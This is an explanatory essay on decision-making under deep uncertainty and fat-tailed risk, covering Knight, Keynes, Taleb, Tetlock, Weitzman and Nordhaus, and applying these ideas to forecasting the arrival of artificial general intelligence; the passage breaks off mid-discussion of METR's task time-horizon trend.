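# Black swans and deep uncertainty: planning for unprecedented technological change

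## Risk, uncertainty and black swans

Planning under deep uncertainty is a branch of decision analysis for choices where the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely the possible outcomes are. Sometimes they cannot even say what the outcomes might be. Economists, statisticians, engineers and policy analysts have contributed to the field, and governments use its methods for long-term decisions about things such as flood defences and water supply.

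Planners usually compare plans by using records of past events to estimate how likely each outcome is. An insurer, for example, counts house fires to estimate their probability, then uses that probability to weigh the cost of each outcome. Some technological changes have no such record because nothing sufficiently like them has happened before. A government preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, has no earlier arrivals of AGI to count. Planners in this position have borrowed ideas from several fields. One of the oldest comes from an economist's attempt to explain business profits.

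### Knight and Keynes

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight observed that a hazard with known odds is, for a business, just another cost. His example was champagne bottles that burst in the cellar. If one bottle in twenty bursts, year after year, a maker who wants to sell 95,000 bottles fills 100,000 and includes the cost of breakage in the price, like wages. An insurer who covers thousands of houses can treat fire the same way, though the owner of a single house cannot.

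Knight identified three sources of probabilities. Some probabilities follow from logic. A perfect die has six equal faces, so the chance of a six is one in six, and there is no need to throw the die a hundred thousand times to find out. Others come only from records. No reasoning from first principles gives the chance that a building will burn this year, so someone has to count fires among similar buildings. The third source is judgement of a more or less unique case, such as Knight's example of a manufacturer considering whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer does some calculations, but the result is an estimate, and there are too few similar decisions to show how often such estimates are wrong.

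Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that one can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind that one cannot, which economists now call *Knightian uncertainty*. Insurers cannot pool it and competitors cannot price it accurately, and Knight thought this was why entrepreneurs earn profits.

Knight saw the difference between risk and uncertainty as a matter of degree, though later writers often treat it as a sharp line. He wrote that the cases differ by degree because no two buildings are exactly alike and no business decision is wholly without parallel. With a loose enough standard of similarity, there is always some class of past cases to draw on, though it may be worth very little. He also described estimating a probability by grouping one person's judgements instead of the situations judged. A manager whose past forecasts mostly came true has a record of sorts, even if every forecast concerned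 something new.

Knight also conceded that someone who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls, and who has to bet, must bet as if the chances were even. His critics have emphasised this concession. Bayesian decision theorists go much further and hold that a person can put a probability on any uncertainty. Knight's answer was that an even bet on the urn is less well founded than an even bet on a fair coin, because we positively know that nothing favours either side of the coin. He thought that people who act on an estimate also estimate how far to trust it, and that what they do depends on both estimates.

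John Maynard Keynes (1937) addressed the same problem in *The General Theory of Employment*, while defending his theory of why investment swings so violently. He wrote that roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. His examples of true uncertainty included the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, and the obsolescence of a new invention. "We simply do not know," he wrote. People still have to act, so they assume that the present will continue, that current prices already sum up the future correctly, or that the majority is better informed than they are. Keynes worried that these assumptions have so little basis that they can collapse suddenly, and investment with them.

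Keynes's claim that there is no scientific basis for any calculable probability in such matters is stronger than Knight's, and probably too strong. A copper trader in 1937 had decades of price data and could reasonably have judged a hundredfold rise less likely than a doubling. The trader had no good way to turn that judgment into a precise probability, and doing so is even harder for a new invention, which has no price history.

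### Black swans and grey swans

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former derivatives trader, popularized the subject in *The Black Swan* (2007). The title refers to the European belief that all swans were white, which lasted until Europeans reached Australia. In the prologue, Taleb defines a black swan as an event that meets three criteria. It lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. Its impact is extreme. People explain it afterward in ways that make it look predictable. Taleb's examples include the First World War, the stock market crash of 1987 and the spread of the internet, so a black swan can be beneficial. A highly expected event that doesn't happen also counts.

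The third criterion concerns what people say after the event, so strictly speaking, nobody can confirm in advance that an event will be a black swan. A planner can only ask how exposed a plan is to such events.

Taleb's best-known illustration is a turkey. In the version in *The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008), the bird is fed every day for 1,000 days, and each day strengthens the statistical case that humans care about its welfare. On day 1,001 it is slaughtered. The turkey's confidence can be calculated with Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of another success after *n* in a row at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten days the turkey would put the chance of a meal tomorrow at 11/12, or 92 per cent. After 1,000 days it would put the chance at 1,001/1,002, or 99.9 per cent, so its confidence is highest on the eve of slaughter. The arithmetic is correct, but 1,000 days of feeding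 contain no information about why the farmer is feeding the turkey, and another 1,000 would add none. Taleb tells of a friend who bought a package of subprime loans because thirty years of history showed the trade to be safe.

The farmer is not surprised. The same event can be a black swan for one observer and a planned event for another, and in a footnote to *On the Plumage of Birds* Taleb rejects the idea of an "objective" black swan for this reason. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the people who planned them.

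Many events that newspapers call black swans were imaginable beforehand. Taleb uses the term *grey swan* for a rare, high-impact event, such as a large earthquake, that people can foresee in kind but whose timing, size or probability is poorly known. GARP, the Global Association of Risk Professionals, quotes him as saying that grey swans are extreme events that one can model, while black swans are "unknown unknowns". It counts the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and COVID-19 among the events that institutions were aware of but poorly protected against. Taleb sometimes uses "black swan" more loosely. The prologue to *The Black Swan* gives the rise of Hitler and the war that followed as an example, but Keynes had already listed a European war among his examples of uncertainty in February 1937, so by then the war was a grey swan, at least for him.

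### Deep uncertainty and its levels

"Black swan" is a name for events. A planner more often needs a name for the state of knowledge in which somebody has to decide, and the usual one is *deep uncertainty*. The definition most people cite comes from three researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, apply the term where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

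- which model describes how the main forces at work affect one another;
- which probabilities to give to the important variables in that model;
- how to value the outcomes.

RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, the organisation's current page on the subject, keeps almost the same wording.

Deep uncertainty is broader than Knight's idea in two respects. First, it includes disagreement over values. Two ministers may accept the same forecast of what AI will do to employment and still disagree about how many lost jobs a faster cure for a disease is worth. Second, it treats disagreement itself as a source of uncertainty. If one adviser puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 per cent and another puts it at 60 per cent, each may feel quite sure, but the government that has to act on their advice faces deep uncertainty. Averaging their estimates gives 31 per cent, which neither adviser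 believes. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that in such conditions expert advice based on predictions can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

Uncertainty also varies in depth. *Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) proposed a scale for analysts who use models to advise policymakers. The examples in the last column apply the scale to AI.

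| Level | What the analyst knows | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | Everything, exactly; an ideal that nobody reaches | None in practice |
| Statistical uncertainty | The possible outcomes and their probabilities | How often a well-tested system misreads an invoice |
| Scenario uncertainty | A range of outcomes, without probabilities | Whether AI raises or lowers junior lawyers' pay over ten years |
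| Recognised ignorance | That the mechanisms are unknown, with little basis even for scenarios | How politics works once machines do most research |
| Total ignorance | Not even that something is missing | Nobody can give one |

The important difference is between the second and third rows. In the first two rows, an analyst can describe the outcomes with a probability distribution. From the third row down, the analyst has to pick some possibilities to study without saying how likely each one is. Walker and colleagues warn that people who consider only statistical uncertainty assume, often without noticing, that their model is roughly right and, as the turkey did, that their data represent the conditions in which they will use the model.

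They also divide recognised ignorance into what research can reduce and what it cannot, though the two are not always easy to tell apart. Research sometimes increases uncertainty, because studying a complicated process closely can reveal unknowns that nobody had suspected. For planning, they borrow a comparison between two kinds of expedition. Captain Cook could chart his course around the globe years ahead. Lewis and Clark, crossing the unexplored American West, knew that they would meet forks in the road but not where or when, so they needed a plan that they could change on the way.

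### Outcomes missing from the list

Most textbook treatments of decision-making under uncertainty assume that the planner can list the possible outcomes. Knight's bettor does not know the proportions in the urn but does know that the ball will be red or black. If the urn also contains a wasp, the problem is that the bettor has not considered the outcome that matters most, rather than that a probability is unknown. Philosophers and economists call this *unawareness*.

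Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as safe refrigerants that neither burned nor poisoned people. The possibility that the chemicals could damage the ozone layer does not seem to have occurred to anyone until decades later, so the chemists had not underrated that risk but failed to consider it at all. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the mechanism only in 1974.

Ordinary probability handles unforeseen outcomes badly. Suppose a planner lists three outcomes of a new technology and gives them probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. These add up to 100, so any fourth outcome has a probability of zero, even if the planner didn't mean to rule it out. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, multiplies the old probability of an outcome by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. The planner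 has to notice the omission and start again with a longer list.

Adding a line for "something else" and giving it, say, 10 per cent helps a little, because it discourages the planner from spending the whole budget on the three named outcomes. But to compare plans, the planner also needs to know how much damage "something else" would do. The line adds 1 million dollars to the expected loss if the damage is 10 million, and 1 billion if it is 10 billion. The planner has no information that favours one figure over the other, and the two may well lead to opposite plans. Nor can anyone say what evidence would make "something else" more likely.

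When a planner knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, they can test a plan against every outcome. When the list of outcomes may be incomplete, they can try to lengthen it, for instance by asking people with other backgrounds, and keep some general capacity in reserve for outcomes they still haven't listed.

### Is advanced AI a black swan?

The arrival of advanced AI is hard to call a black swan in Taleb's sense, because it does not lie outside regular expectations. Alan Turing argued in 1951 that thinking machines would probably surpass human abilities before long. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that could design better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Several of the largest AI companies now state AGI as their goal. People still dispute when advanced AI will arrive, how quickly and in what form, so it is at most a grey swan.

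Taleb might object, since *On the Plumage of Birds* claims that almost no important technology came from design and planning. AI partly fits this claim, because many researchers in the field did not expect training large networks to predict text to lead as far as it did. But researchers could be surprised by the method even after decades of warnings about the result.

Walker and colleagues count "technological surprise" among the sources of uncertainty, and the term covers both breakthroughs and the unexpected side effects of technologies. With AI, the breakthrough has had far more advance discussion than the side effects. Some side effects are already widely expected, such as job losses, automated cyberattacks and systems that escape human control, so they are grey swans rather than black ones. Others may be as unforeseen as ozone depletion was in 1930. No example of these is possible, because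 an effect that someone can name is no longer unforeseen, at least for those who have heard of it.

The answer also depends on the observer, as it did with the turkey. A capability that the staff of an AI company have watched improve for a year may come as a complete shock to a school inspectorate or a small country's finance ministry. For someone who has become certain that AGI will arrive by a particular year, its failure to arrive by then would be a black swan.

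Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, an engineer at Stanford University who studies accident risk, argues in *On “Black Swans” and “Perfect Storms”* (2012) that both terms have become loose names for anything unthinkable or extremely unlikely. She uses "black swan" for events that reflect a lack of knowledge and "perfect storm" for those that reflect chance, as when several familiar conditions coincide. In her view, both industry and government have used the metaphors to justify waiting for an accident before doing anything about the risk. At Fukushima, for example, engineers at TEPCO, the plant's owner, calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could strike the site, far above the height that its defences allowed for. The company asked for further study, and a tsunami struck the plant in 2011.

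The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven shares the complaint about loose usage, but would keep the term and define it more precisely. He defines a black swan as an extreme event that is surprising relative to somebody's present knowledge and beliefs. The event may have been unknown to everyone, known to others but not to the people who did the risk analysis, or known to the analysts but dismissed as too unlikely to matter, which is roughly what happened at Fukushima. Aven's approach has influenced industry guidance. Offshore Norge's *Black Swans*, a guide for Norwegian oil and gas companies, has a section on the meaning of the term "in a risk context" and another on how far a probability depends on the strength of the knowledge behind it.

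Aven's version of the black swan is more useful for AI than the popular one, because two of its three cases have practical remedies. A ministry can ask AI developers and outside researchers what they already know, and it can record its reasons for calling an outcome negligible so that others can check them. Neither remedy works for the third case, an effect that nobody has thought of, but it is not obvious that most surprises from AI will be of that kind.

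## Why averages and probabilities mislead about extreme events

Some hazards leave a record, which planners usually use to estimate the average damage per event and the chance that an event will exceed some threshold. For certain hazards, both estimates mislead even when the record is long and the arithmetic is correct. Whether they do depends on how fast the probability of an event falls as its size grows.

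### Thin and fat tails

Adult height has a thin tail. Suppose men's heights in some country follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm. About one man in 740 is then taller than 196 cm, one in 32,000 is taller than 203 cm, and one in 3.5 million is taller than 210 cm. Each extra 7 cm cuts the chance by a larger factor than the one before. Men taller than 210 cm exceed that height by little more than a centimetre on average, and no single man can noticeably change the average of a large crowd.

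Deaths in wars and epidemics behave very differently. The usual model for a fat tail is the power law:

P(X > K) = (L/K)^α

Here X is the size of an event, K is a threshold, L is the smallest size that counts, and α is the tail index. Doubling the threshold divides the probability of exceeding it by 2^α, whether the step is from 1,000 deaths to 2,000 or from 10 million to 20 million. If L is 1,000 deaths and α is 3, one event in 1,000 kills more than 10,000 people and one in a billion kills more than a million. If α is 0.5, about one event in three kills more than 10,000 and one in 32 kills more than a million.

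*On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2020) distinguishes thin tails from fat ones by dividing the average size of all events above a threshold K by K. As K rises, this ratio approaches 1 for a thin tail, such as that of men's heights, and stays above 1 for a fat one. Fat-tailed disasters therefore have no typical size. "A war" can mean two hundred deaths or tens of millions, so a forecast of war leaves out most of what a planner needs to know.

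Fat tails often come from compounding. An infection that doubles every three days grows from one case to about a million in 60 days, while one that doubles every four days reaches about 33,000, so a forecaster who is off by one day in the doubling time can be wrong about the total by a factor of about thirty. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) gives the general argument. Let r be the total growth over some period, so that the final size is X = e^r, and suppose r has a thin tail, with P(r > y) = e^(−λy). Then P(X > K) = P(r > ln K) = K^(−λ), which is a power law with tail index λ. The index is lower when the growth rate varies more.

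### What happens to the average

For a power law with α above 1, the true average is L·α/(α − 1), where L is the size of the smallest event. At α = 1.13, the average is 8.7 times the smallest event, but half of all events are less than 1.9 times the smallest, and 91 per cent are below the average. A short record probably lacks the few enormous events that raise the true average, so the sample average will usually be too low until one occurs and raises it sharply. Taleb and colleagues report that estimating the average at this value of α takes about 10^14 observations to be as reliable as 30 observations from a bell curve. They suggest treating anything with α of 2.5 or less as impossible to forecast in practice. At α of 1 or less, there is no finite average, and the sample average tends to keep growing as the record lengthens.

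Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, looked for this pattern in 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19, which was then a few months old. The average death toll was 4.9 million and the median 76,000. The Black Death accounts for about 39 per cent of the deaths in their table, and the four largest epidemics for about 82 per cent. Without the Black Death, the average drops to 3 million.

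Cirillo and Taleb first divided the death toll of the largest epidemic so far by the running total of deaths. If the average is finite, this ratio should shrink towards zero as epidemics accumulate, but it did not. Yet the average can't be infinite, since no disease can kill more people than are alive. They therefore stretched the scale so that a death toll equal to the world's population (7.7 billion) became infinite, while much smaller tolls hardly changed. They fitted a tail to the stretched numbers above 200,000 deaths, which left about 25 epidemics, and converted the result back to real deaths.

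They estimated 1/α at 1.62, so α was about 0.62. After the conversion, the expected toll of an epidemic above the 200,000 threshold was 20.1 million, compared with an average of 13.9 million in the record. To check the result, they made 10,000 copies of the data with every death toll shifted at random by up to 20 per cent, and another 10,000 with one to seven epidemics removed. The fitted α stayed below 1 in every copy.

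The estimate is less certain than those checks suggest. The standard error on 1.62 is 0.52, and a value two standard errors lower would mean an α of about 1.7 and a finite average. Cirillo and Taleb grant that more data might lead to an estimate with a finite average, but they expect the sample average to remain unreliable even then.

*Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) reanalyses the same 72 epidemics and raises a more serious objection. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, has a finite average and fits the data about as well as a power law. When Corral drew artificial records of 72 events from such a distribution, they looked like the real record on all of Cirillo and Taleb's tests. The fitted α also rose with the cut-off, from 0.34 for epidemics above 33,000 deaths to 0.45 above 360,000 and past 1 for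 the very largest, whereas a true power law should give a roughly stable value.

Corral then asked how many people an epidemic should be expected to kill once it has killed a million. The raw record gives 21 million, the log-normal gives 109 million, and a power law with α below 1 gives infinity. The estimate depends more on the choice of curve than on the data. Corral accepts that the power law is the more cautious choice and that even the log-normal implies enormous risks, so the disagreement is about the evidence for one particular tail and has little to do with how dangerous epidemics are.

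A separate dataset gives Cirillo and Taleb some support. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues compiled 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945 and measured deaths per year as a share of world population. They found a power-law tail with an index of 0.71.

### The chance of a disaster and the harm to expect

Even if a forecaster gets the probability of passing a threshold exactly right, a planner deciding how much to spend on protection still needs to know G, the expected harm from events above the threshold. G is the size of each such event times its probability, added up over all of them.

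Every event above K does at least K of harm, and this part contributes K·P(K), where P(K) is short for P(X > K). The rest is the harm beyond K. Each further unit of harm occurs only if the event gets that far, so it contributes the probability of reaching that size. Adding up those probabilities gives the second term:

G = K·P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with x running from K upwards

For a power law with α above 1, the integral comes to K·P(K)/(α − 1), so

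G = K·P(K)·α/(α − 1)

If the threshold is a million deaths and the chance of passing it this year is 1 per cent, multiplying the two gives 10,000 expected deaths. Counting how far deaths could exceed the threshold raises the figure to 15,000 if α is 3, 30,000 if α is 1.5 and 110,000 if α is 1.1. The 1 per cent forecast is equally accurate in all three cases.

The chance of an extreme event can fall while the expected harm rises. If the chance of passing a million deaths falls from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent while the tail exponent α falls from 3 to 1.5, expected deaths rise from 15,000 to 24,000. Taleb illustrates this with a trader who tells the boss that the market will probably go up but has bet on a fall. The forecast and the bet are consistent if the market has a 70 per cent chance of gaining 1 per cent and a 30 per cent chance of dropping 10 per cent, because the expected change is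 then a loss of 2.3 per cent.

A planner can also use the power law to work out what size of event to prepare for. The size that has a chance P of being exceeded is K = L·P^(−1/α), so halving P multiplies K by 2^(1/α).

| Tail index α | G as a multiple of K·P(K) | Halving the probability multiplies the size by | Dividing the probability by ten multiplies the size by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.26 | 2.2 |
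| 1.5 | 3 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 1.9 | 8.1 |
| 0.62 | infinite without a cap | 3.1 | 41 |
| 0.5 | infinite without a cap | 4 | 100 |

Suppose an engineer designs a defence for the one-in-100 event when the right standard was one in 200. The defence will be about a fifth too small if α is 3, and only a quarter of the size it should be if α is 0.5. Few people could tell a 1 per cent chance from a 0.5 per cent chance by judgement alone.

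### Taleb and the superforecasters

The gap between P and G underlies a long quarrel between Taleb and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania. Tetlock's team competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community, with questions such as whether the Assad regime in Syria would collapse in 2013. The organisers used the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 80 per cent for an event that happens scores 0.04. Tetlock called the best performers superforecasters.

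Taleb and colleagues criticized this work in their 2020 paper on COVID-19, which appeared in print in 2022. They objected mainly to single-number forecasts. Research groups had predicted the pandemic's death toll, and critics, including the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, had complained that the predictions failed. Taleb and colleagues thought both sides were wrong, because a single number describes a fat-tailed hazard badly even when it turns out to be correct. They also rejected Ioannidis's call to wait for better data, because the decisive observations are rare and arrive too late to act on.

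They granted that a forecaster can do well on yes-or-no questions, because a probability lies between 0 and 1 and the errors stay small. But they called it a "masquerade" to assess tail risk with tournaments of such questions when extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, exists for that purpose. Dutch engineers use this theory to set the height of dykes from extreme sea levels, because the average level would be useless.

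In *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied that tail risk was never the aim. The sponsors wanted analysts to make better judgements about near-future events, so they chose questions about outcomes that experts considered 10 to 90 per cent likely. On more than 400 such questions over four years, average Brier scores were 25 to 70 per cent lower than those of various competitors, including a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information.

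The reply then distinguishes skill at telling threats from harmless cases from the decision about when to sound an alarm. Tetlock and colleagues illustrated this distinction with hypothetical curves loosely based on tournament results. In the table, the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm.

| Share of real threats caught | False-alarm rate, superforecasters | False-alarm rate, regular forecasters |
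|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

Better forecasters improve every point on the curve that policymakers can choose from. Someone who fears a catastrophe as much as Taleb does can choose the bottom row and still get fewer false alarms from the better forecasters. On this view, the two programmes complement each other.

The table looks less encouraging for rare events. Suppose that a threat materialises in one year out of 1,000, that forecasters decide every year whether to sound the alarm, and that the rates in the top row still hold. The superforecasters would raise about 320 false alarms for every real threat they caught, and the regular forecasters about 620. Halving the false alarms is a real gain, but a government would probably stop listening to either group. The rates may not hold for such rare events either. Tetlock and colleagues concede that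 there are sound statistical reasons to expect their methods to become less effective as events become rarer, and that nobody has tested how rare events must be before the gains disappear. Tetlock and others have since begun to study forecasts of existential risks.

Taleb and colleagues had written that some risk claims are frivolous, like some lawsuits, and that they reserve precaution for compounding processes that threaten a whole system. Tetlock and colleagues counter by asking how anyone can tell frivolous claims from serious ones without judging how probable they are. They argue that if nobody may make that judgement, anyone with a frightening enough story can veto a technology, and they mention genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider. And if someone judges the probability without stating it, nobody can check it or try to improve it.

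Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answered with the formula for G, arguing that its second term can be far larger than the first, so skill at predicting P is no evidence of skill at predicting G. They added that a small, well-behaved error in a probability can correspond to an error in the size of the event so large that its average is infinite. They left most of Tetlock's other points unanswered because they thought earlier papers had covered them. They also asked for proof that better probabilities help anyone decide. For example, they asked what a government would do differently if the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea went from 15 to 17 per cent.

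Some of the exchange was just sniping. Tetlock's side challenged Taleb to publish the returns of his hedging strategies, and Taleb's side asked why such good forecasters were not rich. The two sides also disagree about what Taleb and Tetlock argued in a paper they wrote together in 2013.

Tetlock's side never disputed the mathematical difference between P and G, and they agreed that forecasting the death toll in a major war would need different questions and scoring rules. They also have no evidence yet that their methods work on very rare events.

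Taleb's side did not rebut the charge that its approach relies on hidden probabilities. They dismissed false positives as a concept unsuited to risk and insurance, but they did not say how to reject a far-fetched catastrophe without judging it improbable. Asking whether a harm compounds screens out car accidents, but it cannot rank two scenarios that both involve compounding. The claim that a good estimate of P provides "no information" about G also goes too far. In the formula, G is P(K) multiplied by a factor that depends on K and α, so if the shape of the tail stays the same, doubling the probability doubles the expected harm. Tetlock's example of a president who learns in late 2019 that the chance of a pandemic has risen from 1 to 10 per cent is a better test than the move from 15 to 17. That tenfold rise would be worth acting on even without knowing α, although tournaments on yes-or-no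 questions will not reveal α.

### The dismal theorem

The same difficulty arises in cost-benefit analysis. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that standard theory can break down when a catastrophe has no clear upper limit. He called this result the dismal theorem.

Economists ordinarily assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to the poor than to the rich. If the coefficient of relative risk aversion is 2, a common choice, people who have lost half of their consumption value an extra unit four times as much as before, and people who have lost 99 per cent value it 10,000 times as much. Suppose that growth over the next two centuries, after climate damage, follows a bell curve. If economists knew the spread of that curve, the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption would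 be finite.

But they have to estimate the spread from a limited number of studies. Averaging over all the spreads consistent with those studies turns the bell curve into a Student's t distribution, which looks nearly the same in the middle but has tails that shrink only as a power of the loss. Weitzman measures losses on a logarithmic scale, on which the value of an extra unit grows exponentially. Exponential growth eventually outgrows any power, so the expected value of that unit is infinite. More studies make the tail thinner, but no finite number of them makes the expected value finite.

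Weitzman did not believe that the expected value of an extra unit of consumption was really infinite. He put a floor under consumption, set by how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation. Under his theorem, the expected value grows without limit as that sum grows. If the sum is 100 times annual consumption per person, the floor is about 1 per cent of today's consumption; if it is 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1 per cent. At the 1 per cent floor, an extra unit is worth 10,000 times as much as today, so a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the floor adds 0.01 to its expected value. At the 0.1 per cent floor, an extra unit is worth a million times as much as today, so the same chance adds 1, which is as much as a unit is worth today. The analysis therefore depends on how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

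Weitzman drew on 22 studies of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, and added a rough allowance for gases escaping from thawing soils. He estimated a 5 per cent chance of more than 10°C of warming in about two centuries and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C, but called these figures unbelievably crude. He argued that cutting off the tail at some plausible maximum removes the infinity, but makes the result depend on where the analyst cuts.

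Yale economist William Nordhaus accepted in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the choice of distribution matters, but objected that the theorem's conditions were too narrow for many uncertain situations. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) distinguished weak from strong "tail dominance". For example, a rule about how far from a fault line people may build might set the distance at 100 metres when planning for the 100-year earthquake. Under weak dominance, planning for rarer and rarer earthquakes changes the distance but it eventually settles, so the tail matters and ordinary analysis still works. Under strong dominance, which the dismal theorem requires, the distance keeps growing to 200 metres, 400, 1,000 and so on, and there is no best rule.

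Nordhaus thought the theorem's assumptions led to absurd behaviour. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, a society should spend 10 trillion dollars to deflect an asteroid even when the chance of impact is one in 10^1,000,000. He also pointed out that the theorem contains no policies. If nothing can prevent the very worst outcomes, they don't affect which policy is best, however terrible they are.

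Nordhaus then used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core records to derive an upper limit for warming per doubling of carbon dioxide, and suggested cutting the distribution off at about 12°C. He also collected falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, which had a tail index of about 4.2. By his calculation, even an index of 3 would produce the infinity only if risk aversion were at least 4, and Weitzman used 2. Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a "loaded gun" of strong tail dominance.

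The reply deals with the infinity more convincingly than with the underlying worry about extreme outcomes. As Weitzman had already argued, an upper limit on temperature does not limit the damage, because nobody knows what 12°C would do to an economy. The slumps hit single countries that could still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it, which would be impossible in a global collapse. For falls of more than 70 per cent, the index was only about 2.4, with a wide margin of error, and the most extreme points all came from Liberia. Nordhaus wrote that tail events are sometimes extremely important, and he listed other candidates, including earthquakes, financial meltdowns, asteroids and "robotic enslavement". Weitzman answered him in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), and Weitzman (2011) wrote that he cared far more about the basic ideas than about the technicalities.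 Weak tail dominance may be enough for those ideas, since it means that an analyst who leaves out the extremes can recommend the wrong policy.

### When there is no series of events

Estimating a tail index requires a series of comparable events, and even the epidemic record barely provides one. It lists only one epidemic between 750 and 1450, the Black Death, but eleven since 2008. Corral found that it omitted ten Spanish epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people, and doubted that medieval outbreaks are much of a guide to modern ones, which spread differently and meet better defences. The number of epidemics per year has also varied ninefold, according to Marani and colleagues. They estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza was a one-in-181-year event at the time and is a one-in-880-year event now.

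A transition to AGI would happen at most once, so there is no record for estimating its α. An analyst can borrow α from another kind of event, but the result then depends on which kind. With the α of 4.2 from national slumps, the one-in-1,000 event is about five times as large as the smallest in the series, but with the 0.62 from epidemics it is about 70,000 times as large, before any cap. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) tells planners to rely on the general statistics of pandemics unless they have some real reason to think that "this one is different", but AGI has no such statistics.

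The argument about compounding applies at least partly to AI. Harm from a malicious program that copies itself can grow like an epidemic, while harm from a faulty diagnostic tool in one hospital cannot. A planner therefore has reason to suspect a fat tail in the first case but cannot say how fat it is. Some harms that AI may cause, such as cyberattacks and market crashes, happen often enough to leave a record, and insurers can estimate the tails of those loss distributions as the records grow.

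## Forecasting AI when precedent gives little guidance

Without a series of similar past events, forecasters can estimate an event's probability from how often events in a wider class occur, or they can extrapolate the trend in a quantity that people have measured for years. Forecasters have tried both methods on AI, and enough of their forecasts have come due since 2022 to compare them with what happened.

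### Reference classes and Laplace's rule

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to supply a starting probability. Forecasting from a reference class works well for railways. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, found that rail projects cost on average about 45 per cent more than planned. A minister whose engineers promise a line for 1 billion dollars should therefore start from about 1.45 billion, and only then consider why this line might be different. The method assumes that the causes of past overruns will also affect the new line.

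AGI could be placed in several reference classes, but it fits none of them well. If the class is changes that transformed the whole human economy, the usual members are farming and industry, or two in roughly 10,000 years, which is about 2 per cent per century. If the class is goals pursued by a large and well-funded scientific field, the success rate is far higher, though it depends on how many abandoned goals people remember. A loose enough standard of similarity always yields some class, as Knight pointed out, and no test identifies the right one in advance.

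The narrowest reference class contains only the event itself, which has not happened in any year so far. Laplace's rule of succession, the source of the turkey's confidence, also applies here. It assumes that the event has the same unknown chance of happening every year and that, before the first year, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After n years without the event, the rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that it happens next year.

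Historians usually date AI research from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Counting from then gives 70 years without AGI by 2026, and a chance of 1/72, or 1.4 per cent, that it arrives in the following year. Another forecaster might object that computers were far too small for most of those years, and start counting in 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. Ten years without AGI give a chance of 1/12, or 8.3 per cent. After n years without AGI, the chance that it arrives within the next m years is m/(n + m + 1), so the chance for the next ten years is 12 per cent counting from 1956 and 48 per cent counting from 2016.

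There is no mathematical reason to prefer either date. The later start gives a higher number mainly because the rule begins at even odds and needs a long run of failures to bring them down. In 1956 it would have given AGI a one-in-two chance of arriving within a year, which nobody should have believed. The rule also treats all years alike, although far more people and computing power are devoted to AI now than in 1966. It is probably most useful as a check on overconfidence. Anyone who puts next year's chance of AGI at one in a million needs some argument beyond the seventy years without it.

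### A trend that held

Forecasters can extrapolate a trend without having a class of similar events to consult. But they must assume that whatever has been changing the quantity will keep changing it at the same rate, and that the quantity will still measure what the planner cares about at the forecast date.

The best-known trend in AI comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. Its staff time skilled people on software tasks, give AI agents the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates an agent's success rate to the time people needed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the task length, measured by the time people need, at which the curve predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. A stricter version uses 80 per cent. In March 2025, METR reported that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled about every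 seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February by the AI company Anthropic.

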